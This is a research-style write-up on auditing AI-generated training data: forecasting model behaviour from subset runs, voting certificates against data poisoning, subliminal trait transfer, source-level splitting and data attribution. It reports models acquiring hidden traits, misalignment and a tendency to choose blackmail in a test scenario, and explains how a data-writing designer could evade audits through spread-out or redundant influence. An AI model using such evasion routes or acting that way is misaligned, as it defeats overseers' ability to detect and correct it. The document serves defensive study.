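| Misalignment from examples of cheating on tasks | 970: 6.7% | 194 + 776 clean: 15.7% |
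| Misreading handwritten digits that carry a white patch | 500: 9.8% | 500 + 9,000 clean: 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 altered lists alone, for as many steps as with the largest mixture, still produced no German. Using 20 times as many altered lists produced German in at most 4 percent of answers. The clean examples also have to resemble the altered ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

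Their explanation is that the altered examples always combine a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, with the trigger. The model can't tell which of the two goes with speaking German, and it tends to attribute the German to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In a simplified regression model, the fraction of the trait that the trained model shows is

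L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of altered and clean examples, and q measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. The two fractions in the denominator show why both kinds of data are necessary, since a shortage of either keeps L small.

We can use the formula to compare ways of splitting the data. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, the full German dataset gives L = 0.76. A random half gives 0.61, a random tenth gives 0.24, the altered examples alone give 0.03, and the clean ones alone give 0. An auditor who tested each source separately would approve both and miss the behavior. Shards would have the same problem if the rule for assigning examples separated the two sources,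 whether by chance or because a designer who knew the rule arranged it. Random subsets avoid this because nearly all of them contain both altered and clean examples.

The formula is probably too optimistic about small subsets. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 altered lists to learn the behavior, even with 100,000 clean ones. A random tenth of the full dataset contains about the same number of altered lists and only 10,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also found that the same share of altered examples could produce a high rate of the behavior in a large dataset and 0 percent in a small one, so the behavior depends on the number of altered examples as well as their combination.

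Subset models could also show a behavior that the full-data model has lost by the end of training, because they usually train for fewer steps. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, instead of a small set of added weights, the German answers usually appeared and then vanished in later passes through the data.

Combinations can also extend across stages of training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes how training on documents can link two behaviors of a character, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. The effect may not be measurable before that fine-tuning. An auditor who tests subset models right after the document stage would miss it at any subset size. To detect it, the auditor would have to put the subset models through the later stages too.

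### Small runs without an adversary

Developers already rely on small training runs to choose data for large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), the largest public test of this practice, covers 1,050 models trained on 25 collections of text, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It tests whether results from small models can predict which of two collections will produce the better large model. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted this correctly for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

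Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of fitting a curve through several sizes, and none beat ranking the collections at one size with the same amount of computing. This is discouraging for an auditor who hopes to extrapolate from several subset sizes, although their small runs shrink the model along with the data, while an auditor's subset models keep the full architecture.

Some benchmarks gave almost no information until the small runs passed a certain amount of compute, after which predictions improved steadily. Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of whether it chose that answer. This made five common benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable from runs that used 0.01 percent of the large run's compute. An auditor could likewise measure the probability that subset models give to a flattering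 response, even if they never produce one. This could reveal a behavior that is close to appearing, but nobody has shown that it works for triggers or for data written to evade it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in a small run's learning rate could also change which of two datasets looked better. They recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate, which brought the rank correlation between small and large models above 0.95 across 23 datasets. At a very low rate, a dataset's effect is close to the sum of its examples' separate effects, and the less predictable interactions between training steps nearly vanish.

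This remedy could backfire for an auditor. A very low learning rate might hide the thresholds and combination effects that the subset models are meant to reveal, because both depend on interactions between examples. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues found that lower learning rates increased the number of altered examples needed.

If the subset runs use a smaller or different model from the one the developer plans to train, the two models could respond to different examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each harmful example contributes to emergent misalignment. Different models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential ones varied with the family and size of the model.

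Even a smooth measure can be hard to extrapolate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions of clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, C·p^γ, where p is the share of text that is corrupted, but both C and γ drifted during training and increased with model size. A curve fitted to short runs would therefore be wrong for a long run, even at the same p.

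Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. In one version, γ is 0.6 when the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples, and 1.33 when examples far outnumber parameters. Halving the corrupted share reduces the damage by 34 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. If something similar holds for language models, an auditor's test run that uses the same architecture but less data is closer to the first case than the full run is, and its results may follow a different law.

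### What random subsets would show

The table assumes that the auditor measures each subset model separately and that the test prompts can reveal the behavior. In every row but the last, the second assumption means that subset models would show the behavior on those prompts, perhaps at a lower rate than the full-data model.

| Pattern | Main evidence | Result with random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a fixed number of examples, and the data has barely enough | Souly and colleagues | Small subsets miss it; large ones may understate it |
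| Needs a fixed number of examples, and the data has many times more | Souly and colleagues | Reveal |
| Depends on the share of altered examples | Draganov and colleagues; Epifano | Reveal, if the subset is large enough to teach the behavior |
| Many harmless examples lean the same way | Graham and colleagues | Probably reveal, but untested |
| Needs altered and clean examples together | Clarke and colleagues | Understate, or miss if too few altered examples remain; testing each source separately misses it |
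| Appears only after a later training stage | *Behavioral Couplings* | Miss, unless the subset models go through that stage |
| Appears early in training and then fades | Clarke and colleagues | May overstate |

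## When one AI system writes the whole dataset

The certificates described so far bound the effect of a few changes to a dataset. They are useless against a designer who writes every example, because that designer can influence every shard, sample and batch.

### Why no vote margin is large enough

With k shards, the partition theorem can certify against at most k/2 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. A designer who writes the whole dataset can affect all k shards. Adding shards doesn't help, because the number the designer can affect grows along with the limit. The bound for random samples fails too, because every sample contains examples that the designer can change.

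The guarantee disappears long before the designer's share of the data reaches 100 percent. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment used 50,000 examples in 500 shards of 100. If one designer wrote a share p of such a dataset and a hash spread those examples among the shards, the probability that a given shard contains none of them would be about (1 − p)^100.

| Designer's share of the data | Shards with at least one of its examples |
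|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 of 500 |
| 0.7% | 252 of 500 |
| 2% | 434 of 500 |
| 5% | 497 of 500 |

A designer who wrote only 0.7 percent of the examples can reach more than half the shards, which is more than the theorem can certify against. In practice, the danger depends on whether a designer can make all parts of a dataset push the trained model in the same direction without anyone noticing. Experiments with AI-written data suggest that this can happen even when nobody intends it.

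### Traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same starting model on the rest. The new model showed a much stronger preference for owls, although it had trained only on numbers. The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and when the data was code or mathematical reasoning. In one experiment, a misaligned model wrote the data. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned, but the model trained on it still became misaligned. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers' own reading reliably found the traits in the data.

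Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the teacher and student began with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. Roughly, the teacher is a slightly shifted copy of the starting model, and training the student to imitate any of its outputs shifts the student in the same direction. The trait therefore doesn't depend on a few special examples that a hash could confine to a few shards.

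If the shards are large enough, every shard model will acquire the trait and the vote for it will be unanimous, with the largest possible radius. The models will agree only because one system wrote all the shards, but an auditor might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

If the shards are too small, none of the models will show the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, measured how much data is needed to pass on a trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, either changing all the weights or using LoRA adapters of different ranks. The rank limits how many directions an adapter can change each weight matrix in. After training on 25,800 sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent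 for a student with a rank-1 adapter. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every adapter they tested passed on the preference strongly.

For a dataset of 500,000 such sequences, models fully fine-tuned on a random 5 percent would give almost no warning. Extra passes are a poor substitute for more data. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800. An auditor could train some subset models with rank-1 adapters to make hidden preferences easier to see. Nobody has tested this against a designer, and if the final run used full fine-tuning, the results could warn of a hidden preference but not forecast the outcome.

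The earlier *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and full fine-tuning also transferred it when given more data.

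Nief and colleagues also report a case in which a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9 percent when there was no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9 percent. An auditor who omits the system prompt used in training could miss most of such an effect.

### Dropping examples and replacing them

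Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published in June 2026, examines habits that Gemini models had acquired, rather than artificial traits such as favorite animals. These habits include date confusion, in which a model doubts that the year is 2026, and a tendency to choose blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Supervised fine-tuning was a natural place to look for the cause because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, rather than from later reinforcement learning.

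The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo, an open model, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to them. The model showed both habits when trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. The prompts were the same, so the difference had to come from the answers.

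Next, the researchers looked at the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the date confusion remained. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts on which either model played a role.

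Deleting the most suspicious examples had almost no effect, because Gemini's other answers were enough to bring the habit back. Replacing them worked, perhaps because the new answers showed the model how to behave instead. That would fit Epifano's finding that correcting bad medical answers works better than deleting them. Google DeepMind doesn't think this is subliminal learning in the strict sense, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro began with different weights. The remaining answers may contain milder versions of the habit or suggest a general character that includes it.

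This partly helps forecasters, because a habit that remains after its most obvious examples are removed should also appear in models trained on large enough random subsets of the data. But retraining without one topic can wrongly suggest that the topic had nothing to do with the habit.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, got similar results with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and about 25,000 examples. They scored each example for its likely contribution to a habit, removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 percent did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Refusing harmful requests was the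 only habit they could clearly filter out.

The influence may have been spread across all the data, but Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that the starting model had already learned the habits of an AI assistant and almost any fine-tuning data could bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits. A filter can therefore fail even if the designer didn't put the behavior into every example, so an auditor should also check what the starting model does after training on unrelated data.

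Filtering did work when the harmful data came from one known source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing a random half of the mixture lowered this to 13.9 percent, while using source labels to remove the financial advice lowered it to zero. A reliable record of who wrote each example can evidently be more useful than a method for finding bad examples.

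### Counting sources instead of examples

The same record can restore a certificate. Suppose each example carries a reliable label for its source, and the hash uses only this label to choose a shard. All the examples from one source then go to the same shard, so a compromised source can change at most one vote, however many examples it wrote. The proof of the partition theorem still works with "source" in place of "example", and the radius is then measured in sources.

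Suppose that 15 designers independently write one shard each, and that two are compromised, but the auditor doesn't know which. The shard models vote 11 to 4 that a response should not flatter the user. The lead is 7, so the radius is 3. Two compromised designers can change at most two votes. They could have turned a 13 to 2 vote into this one, or could turn this one into 9 to 6, but the winner is the same in every case. The smallest majority that is safe against two compromised designers is 10 to 5.

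The auditor can also bound the behavior rate. Suppose the 13 honest shards produce rates from 0.04 to 0.16 in steps of 0.01, and the two compromised ones produce 0.85 and 0.95. The median of all 15 is 0.11. With repeatable training, replacing any two shards would leave the median between 0.09 and 0.13. The average is 0.21, and replacing two shards could move it anywhere from 0.09 to 0.33. These limits don't apply to a single model trained on all 15 shards, which would learn from the two compromised ones.

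To get closer to the full dataset, the auditor could train each model on several sources. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, work out the certificate for this case. In federated learning, many devices or organizations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. The method is a form of bagging that samples clients instead of examples. If m of n clients are malicious and each model uses k clients, the share of possible subsets that contain a malicious client is

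q = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. The vote is again safe if the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, exceeds 2q. On MNIST, with 1,000 clients and ten per model, the vote was correct and certified against 20 malicious clients for 88 percent of test images.

The table applies the formula to the 15 designers, assuming that the auditor trains a model on every possible subset.

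| Designers per model | Share of the data | Models with a compromised designer | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 13% | 26% | 51% |
| 3 | 20% | 37% | 74% |
| 4 | 27% | 48% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 57% | Impossible |

For the vote to withstand two compromised designers, each model can train on at most four of the 15 shards, or 27 percent of the data. Counting sources makes the certificate meaningful again but doesn't close the size gap.

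Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* why source labels help in principle. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the examples in one dataset, no learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error, however much data it has. But if the data comes from several labeled sources and the attacker controls fewer than half of them, a learner can get arbitrarily close once each source supplies enough examples. The proof uses a filter that measures the distance between two sources as the largest difference in average loss that any candidate model has on them. The filter keeps a source only if it is close enough to at least half of the others.

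This guarantee does not hold for a learner that merges the data and ignores which source each example came from. For yes-or-no tasks, Konstantinov and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls a share α of the sources can, on some tasks, push such a learner's error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. If the attacker controls two of 15 sources, this bound is about 1.9 percent, and collecting more data from each source does not lower it.

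The positive result assumes that the honest sources draw examples from the same distribution. If one honest source writes about medicine and another about law, the filter may reject both. The guarantee is also limited to average error, which a rare trigger hardly affects.

### What should count as a source

The unit has to match the fault the auditor is worried about. The table gives an analysis of four ways to split AI-written data.

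| Split by | Confines | Does not confine |
|---|---|---|
| Generation session | Misleading text that the designer read in one session | A fault in the designer's weights or standing instructions |
| Designer model | A fault in one model's weights | A fault that several models inherited from the same ancestor |
| Supplier | Tampering by one company | A fault in a model that several suppliers use |
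| Time period | An attack that starts and stops | A fault present from the beginning |

If one AI system writes a dataset in 15 sessions, the auditor can still use the 15 shards to certify against a bad web page that the system read in one session. The certificate gives no protection against the system itself, which wrote all 15 shards.

Wang and Feizi develop the split by time in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. They point out that an attacker can often post more bad examples easily but can't add them to data collected earlier. Their method, temporal aggregation, trains a new model in each period on data from the last n periods and takes a vote among the latest k models. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models, however many examples it adds. For instance, if each month's model trains on the last three months of data, a two-month attack affects at most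 four models. The certificate then follows from the vote count as usual. A second version covers attacks that began within a set time before data collection ended.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on predicting news headlines' categories, using about 192,000 headlines published over 71 months. They trained each model on one month of data and had 24 models vote. The method certified a sizable share of its predictions against attacks lasting six to nine months, or starting eight to 11 months before the end. It was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which scored 54 percent.

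The proof requires timestamps that the attacker can't falsify, so the auditor should record when each example arrived instead of trusting dates in the file. Even then, the method helps little when a designer writes the whole dataset in a few days. It is better suited to data that builds up over months, such as user feedback, when someone might compromise the AI system partway through. If a model trained on March's poisoned data helps write April's examples, the fault may continue into later periods even after the attacker is gone.

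*Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) introduces feature partition aggregation, which changes the unit in another way by splitting the columns of a dataset instead of its rows. Suppose each column holds readings from a different weather sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can alter every example, so dividing the examples among shards doesn't help. If each model uses only its own group of columns, the corrupted sensor affects only one vote. The certified radius still follows from the vote count, but it is now a number of features. It also covers changes to the same features in the test input.

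The median certificate covered 13 pixels on CIFAR-10, 12 on MNIST and four features on weather data, even if the attacker altered those features in every training example. But the main version of the defense assumes that the attacker does not change the labels. In fine-tuning, the responses take the place of labels, and the designer writes them.

Text also has no columns outside a designer's control. Splitting a model's internal representation of the text probably wouldn't separate the designer's influence either. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, a 2026 study of subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, students learned to match a random subset of the dimensions of the teacher's hidden state. Once the subset reached 500 dimensions, still far fewer than the model's full width, the students' preference stayed close to the teacher's. The study concludes that the signal is broadly distributed,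 so each group of dimensions would probably carry it.

### Whether the designers are independent

The source-level certificate holds as long as the number of compromised designers stays within the radius, even if the shard models' mistakes are not independent. Independence matters when the auditor tries to justify the assumption that the number stays within the radius.

Suppose each of the 15 designers has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, more than three designers are compromised about 0.5 percent of the time, so a radius of 3 is usually enough. If all 15 are versions of one base model and the fault lies in that model, they have a 5 percent chance of all being compromised at once. The certificate then fails about ten times as often, even though the vote count and the radius look the same.

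Shared ancestry can also be partial. With five base models and three designers built on each, two faulty base models would compromise six shards. The vote would be safe only if it were at least 14 to 1. The auditor could instead treat each base model as one source and use five larger shards, whose vote would have to be unanimous to withstand two faulty base models. Different names and companies are weak evidence of independence, since designers may have trained on each other's output or received the same instructions.

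Models without a common ancestor can influence each other too. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between most pairs of different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably came from the same checkpoint. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more thoroughly with small Pythia and OLMo models. They trained students on number sequences from teachers that favored an animal and compared these students with controls. The table shows the share of students that favored the animal more than every control did, and how much their preference rose.

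| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in points | Largest rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but it occurred in every condition and was occasionally large. For Pythia, the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the general weakness. Training on the teacher's data works like adding a fixed direction to the student's hidden states, and part of that direction is specific to the teacher's model.

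An auditor could therefore require that no designer share a base model with the model it writes data for. This should weaken the subliminal route, but it won't block traits that ordinary text can carry, such as the preferences that Draganov and colleagues passed between model families. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found subtle traces of the preferences in that text, which people and language models could often identify.

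The auditor also shouldn't test a designer's data only on the designer's own base model, because data that has little effect on that model may have a larger effect on another. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher built on a different model passed on more of its preference than one built on the student's own base model.

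### A trusted core with an AI-written share

Many datasets will combine examples from a trusted source with a known number from an AI designer. Suppose a dataset has a trusted core of 9,000 examples and another 1,000 written by the designer. Hashing the examples into 100 shards would put AI-written examples in practically every shard. If the auditor instead puts the core in 90 shards and the AI-written examples in the other ten, the designer controls at most ten votes. If the models trained on 60 of the 90 core shards vote against flattery, the ensemble will too, whatever the designer writes, and the auditor can establish this before the designer starts. The drawback is that the ensemble can't learn anything from the designer that the core models clearly outvote.

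If the developer wants a single model trained on everything, the auditor can keep the whole core in every training run and sample only the AI-written examples. Let β be the largest change in the average behavior rate when a run includes one more AI-written example. With all of the core and half of the AI-written examples in each run, the stability bound limits the size gap to 500β. Halving the whole dataset would give a limit of 5,000β, if β were the same. For β = 0.0001, the two limits are 0.05 and 0.5. The auditor still has to assume a value for β, but only for the 1,000 AI-written examples. The proofs that carry a forecast over from a trusted dataset need no such assumption, but 1,000 changes are far too many for them at any practical level of privacy.

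Google DeepMind researchers tested how behavior changes with one AI system's share of the data by randomly mixing Gemini's and Olmo's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Date confusion rose almost linearly with Gemini's share, so an auditor could have forecast it fairly well from the all-Olmo and all-Gemini results. Blackmail rose faster, so a linear forecast would have underestimated it at low shares. It increased even in a test that used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, and Olmo's for the rest. One of the models had refused a request on each of those 89 prompts.

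A small AI-written share is therefore not necessarily a small risk. The auditor should train on the core alone to get a baseline, then add random portions of the AI-written examples and measure the difference. The German answers in Clarke and colleagues' experiments showed that testing the AI-written examples by themselves is not enough.

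## The cost of retraining and cheaper substitutes

Training a hundred subset models usually takes more compute than training the one model whose behavior the auditor wants to forecast. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, compute is roughly proportional to the number of examples, so training M models on s of N examples each takes about as much compute as M·s/N full runs. The margin in the table is the sampling error at 95 percent confidence from Hoeffding's inequality, and it excludes any error from the subsets being smaller than the full dataset.

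| Design | Models | Share of the data each | Cost in full runs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rehearsal | 1 | 100% | 1 | – |
| Disjoint shards | 100 | 1% | 1 | – |
| Random subsets | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.14 |
| Random subsets | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.30 |
| Random subsets | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0.14 |
| Random subsets | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.04 |

Training a separate model on each disjoint shard takes about as much compute in total as one full run, however many shards there are, because each example appears in only one shard. Random subsets overlap, and training on the same example in more than one subset adds compute. If the auditor fixes the number of updates instead of the number of passes, each model takes as much compute as a full run, whatever the size of its subset.

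A full rehearsal takes only one run, so training 100 models on half the data each would not save computing. An auditor would do it to avoid creating the full-data model or to look for combination effects. Very small subsets do save computing as a first stage, since ten models each trained on a hundredth of the data together use only a tenth of the computing of a full run.

Even designs that require many training runs are practical for fine-tuning. In an example from *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026), ten fine-tuning runs take about 30 GPU-hours. At that rate, training 100 models on subsets of the data would take about 30 GPU-hours if each subset held a tenth of the data, and 150 if each held half. Few developers could repeat their largest pretraining run even once, so an auditor of pretraining data would have to use smaller models, which may respond to different examples.

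Running the models takes additional compute after training. An auditor who tests 100 models on 1,000 prompts needs to generate 100,000 responses once, whereas a developer who deploys an ensemble has to run it for every response to a user. Ghitu and Wicker's 500-shard ensemble took 150 seconds per response when its models ran in sequence.

### Datamodels

Data attribution methods estimate the results of retraining a model without retraining it. They are usually used to predict how the model's output would change if certain examples had been missing from its training data.

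Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, answer it by fitting a formula to the results of many training runs. The input is a list of which examples are in a subset S. The output is a prediction for one chosen test image of the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. The formula is linear:

predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in S.

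The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, so most of the θᵢ are zero. For new random halves of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predictions and the results of actual training was above 0.99.

To reach this accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data and another 1.5 million on random tenths. Each set took as much computation as 150,000 training runs on the full data. This was feasible because training on half the data took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, and because they could use the same models for every test image. With a well-chosen penalty, 10,000 models gave better predictions than 300,000 without one, but 10,000 is still far more than an auditor of language models could train.

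Training runs on subsets of a single size can't determine a datamodel's prediction for the full dataset. If each subset contains half of the N examples, adding a constant c to every example's weight and subtracting cN/2 from the intercept θ₀ leaves the predictions for those subsets unchanged but raises the prediction for the full dataset by cN/2. Both versions fit the runs equally well. The choice between them depends on the penalty used in fitting, which pulls weights toward zero and so amounts to an assumption about how training works.

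The assumption worked well on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full dataset, choosing them by several rules, such as similarity to the test image. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96. Ilyas and colleagues don't expect the formula to work for every subset. They also found that datamodels fitted at different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

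### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) needs only one training run to start from. It takes a complete record of that run and one measurement of the finished model, such as its loss on a test question. For each training example, it then computes an influence, which is how fast the measurement would change if the example counted slightly more in training. To predict the effect of deleting a set of examples, MAGIC adds up their influences and reverses the sign.

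The calculation works backward from the finished model. At each training step, it finds how a small change to the model at that point would have altered the final measurement, then uses this to find the effect of each example in the batch. Storing the model after every step would take too much memory. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, describes how to avoid this by saving occasional checkpoints and rerunning the updates to rebuild the models in between.

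Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, predicts what a model's loss would be if some of its training data were deleted. When they deleted a random 1 percent of the data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for the language model. MAGIC became less accurate as the deletions grew toward 20 percent. It also requires smooth training, in which a slight change in an example's weight has a predictable effect, and many standard training procedures must be adjusted to meet this condition.

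Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, but only one is needed for a behavior rate averaged over 1,000 prompts. The auditor would need a smooth version of the rate, such as the average probability of a flattering response, because a yes-or-no verdict has no useful derivative.

An auditor who wants each prompt's influences separately can reduce computation by combining prompts. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of measurements. Their method, SPELL, makes a limited number of passes, each for a different sum, and estimates every prompt's influences from the results. The table shows the average rank correlation for 500 test queries after random deletions of 1 percent.

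| Model | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Small language model, fine-tuned on stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than the other low-compute methods tested, but cutting the number of passes by 80 percent still reduced the correlation by nearly half. Each pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 100 passes would also take more compute than training 100 models on half the data each.

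### Random deletions and chosen ones

A method can accurately predict the effects of random deletions and still fail on data that someone has chosen. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains ten copies of one example, and any single copy is enough to teach a behavior. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so each copy has an influence near zero. A method that adds influences would predict that deleting all ten also changes nothing, but the behavior would disappear. Tests on random deletions of 1 percent would not reveal the error, because the chance that such a deletion includes all ten copies is less than one in 10²⁰.

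A designer could build in this kind of redundancy on purpose, and it also arises by accident, as with the date confusion in Google DeepMind's experiments.

*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) tries to account for redundancy in pretraining data by scoring whole subsets of documents. It uses a compact summary of how each document would move a reference model. The score adds up the documents' relevance to a benchmark, then adjusts for how far they push the model in the same direction. If two documents each push the model by one unit, the squared length of their combined push is 4 when the pushes point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles, so duplicates receive a larger penalty.

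Building the summaries took 0.27 days, and scoring 100,000 subsets took about five seconds. With a 50-million-parameter model, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.17 for the best alternative. Most of that correlation comes from the adjustment, since relevance alone had a correlation of 0.09. A correlation of 0.36 is still too weak for a forecast, and Min and colleagues describe the underlying theory as an approximation with no guarantee for full training.

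*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) comes closest to a proof. Its method estimates the joint effects of examples as well as their separate ones, and its error bound applies to any small set of deletions, including a set chosen because the examples are closely related. For an error of ε, the preparation takes on the order of 1/ε² training runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400.

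The bound depends on a stability condition, which requires joint effects to shrink very quickly as the groups of examples get larger. Gunn found that the condition held in a small set of experiments with a tiny language model. A designer who knew about the condition could look for a dataset that violates it.

Neither MAGIC nor Gunn's method can forecast the designer's run, because both start from a completed run on the designer's data, and by then the auditor can test the model directly. They are more useful afterward, for finding which examples caused a behavior or what a small correction to the data would do. An auditor could apply MAGIC to a run on half the data, giving the other half a weight of zero, to estimate the effect of adding it. But doubling the dataset is a much larger change than the deletions at which MAGIC's accuracy was already declining.

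### How few examples can decide an output

Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to find small sets of training images that determine a particular output. For each of 300 test images, they removed the training images with the largest datamodel weights, retrained several models, and checked whether the models now got the test image wrong. Retraining confirmed the predicted error for more than 90 percent of the test images.

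Removing at most 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough to change the output on about half of the test images (the paper's introduction puts the figure below 200). Removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth of them. Changing labels was more effective, and 35 wrong labels could change the output on half of the test images. These figures are upper limits on the number of changes needed, since a better search might find smaller sets. Levine and Feizi's best voting classifier on the same dataset was certified against about 11 times as many wrong labels for half of the images, so voting can make a classifier far more robust than ordinary training does.

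Finding the influential examples doesn't show whether anyone planted them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then tended to label pictures of people in hats as cats. The altered dataset is plausible, because an unaltered one could also contain cats in hats. Ordinary data also contains triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball".

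Every method for detecting backdoors therefore relies on some assumption. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, partition certificates assume that a model can do its task using only features that appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. They consider this unrealistic because many useful features in real datasets are rare. If the assumption fails, the certificate stays valid, but the vote becomes inaccurate or the certified radius becomes small.

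They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that an additional training example with it changes the model's output more than one with any other feature. They tested this with datamodels built, for each of eight attacks, from 100,000 models trained on half the data. In seven cases, the resulting measure separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where 5 percent of the images carried the trigger, the AUROC was only 0.61, apparently because half of the 2,500 poisoned images were enough to produce the full effect and adding more made no difference. Training on 30 percent of the data instead raised it to 0.99.

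An auditor may therefore need more than one subset size. Large subsets give better forecasts, but the cause of a behavior can be easier to find with subsets small enough that the behavior varies between the models trained on them.

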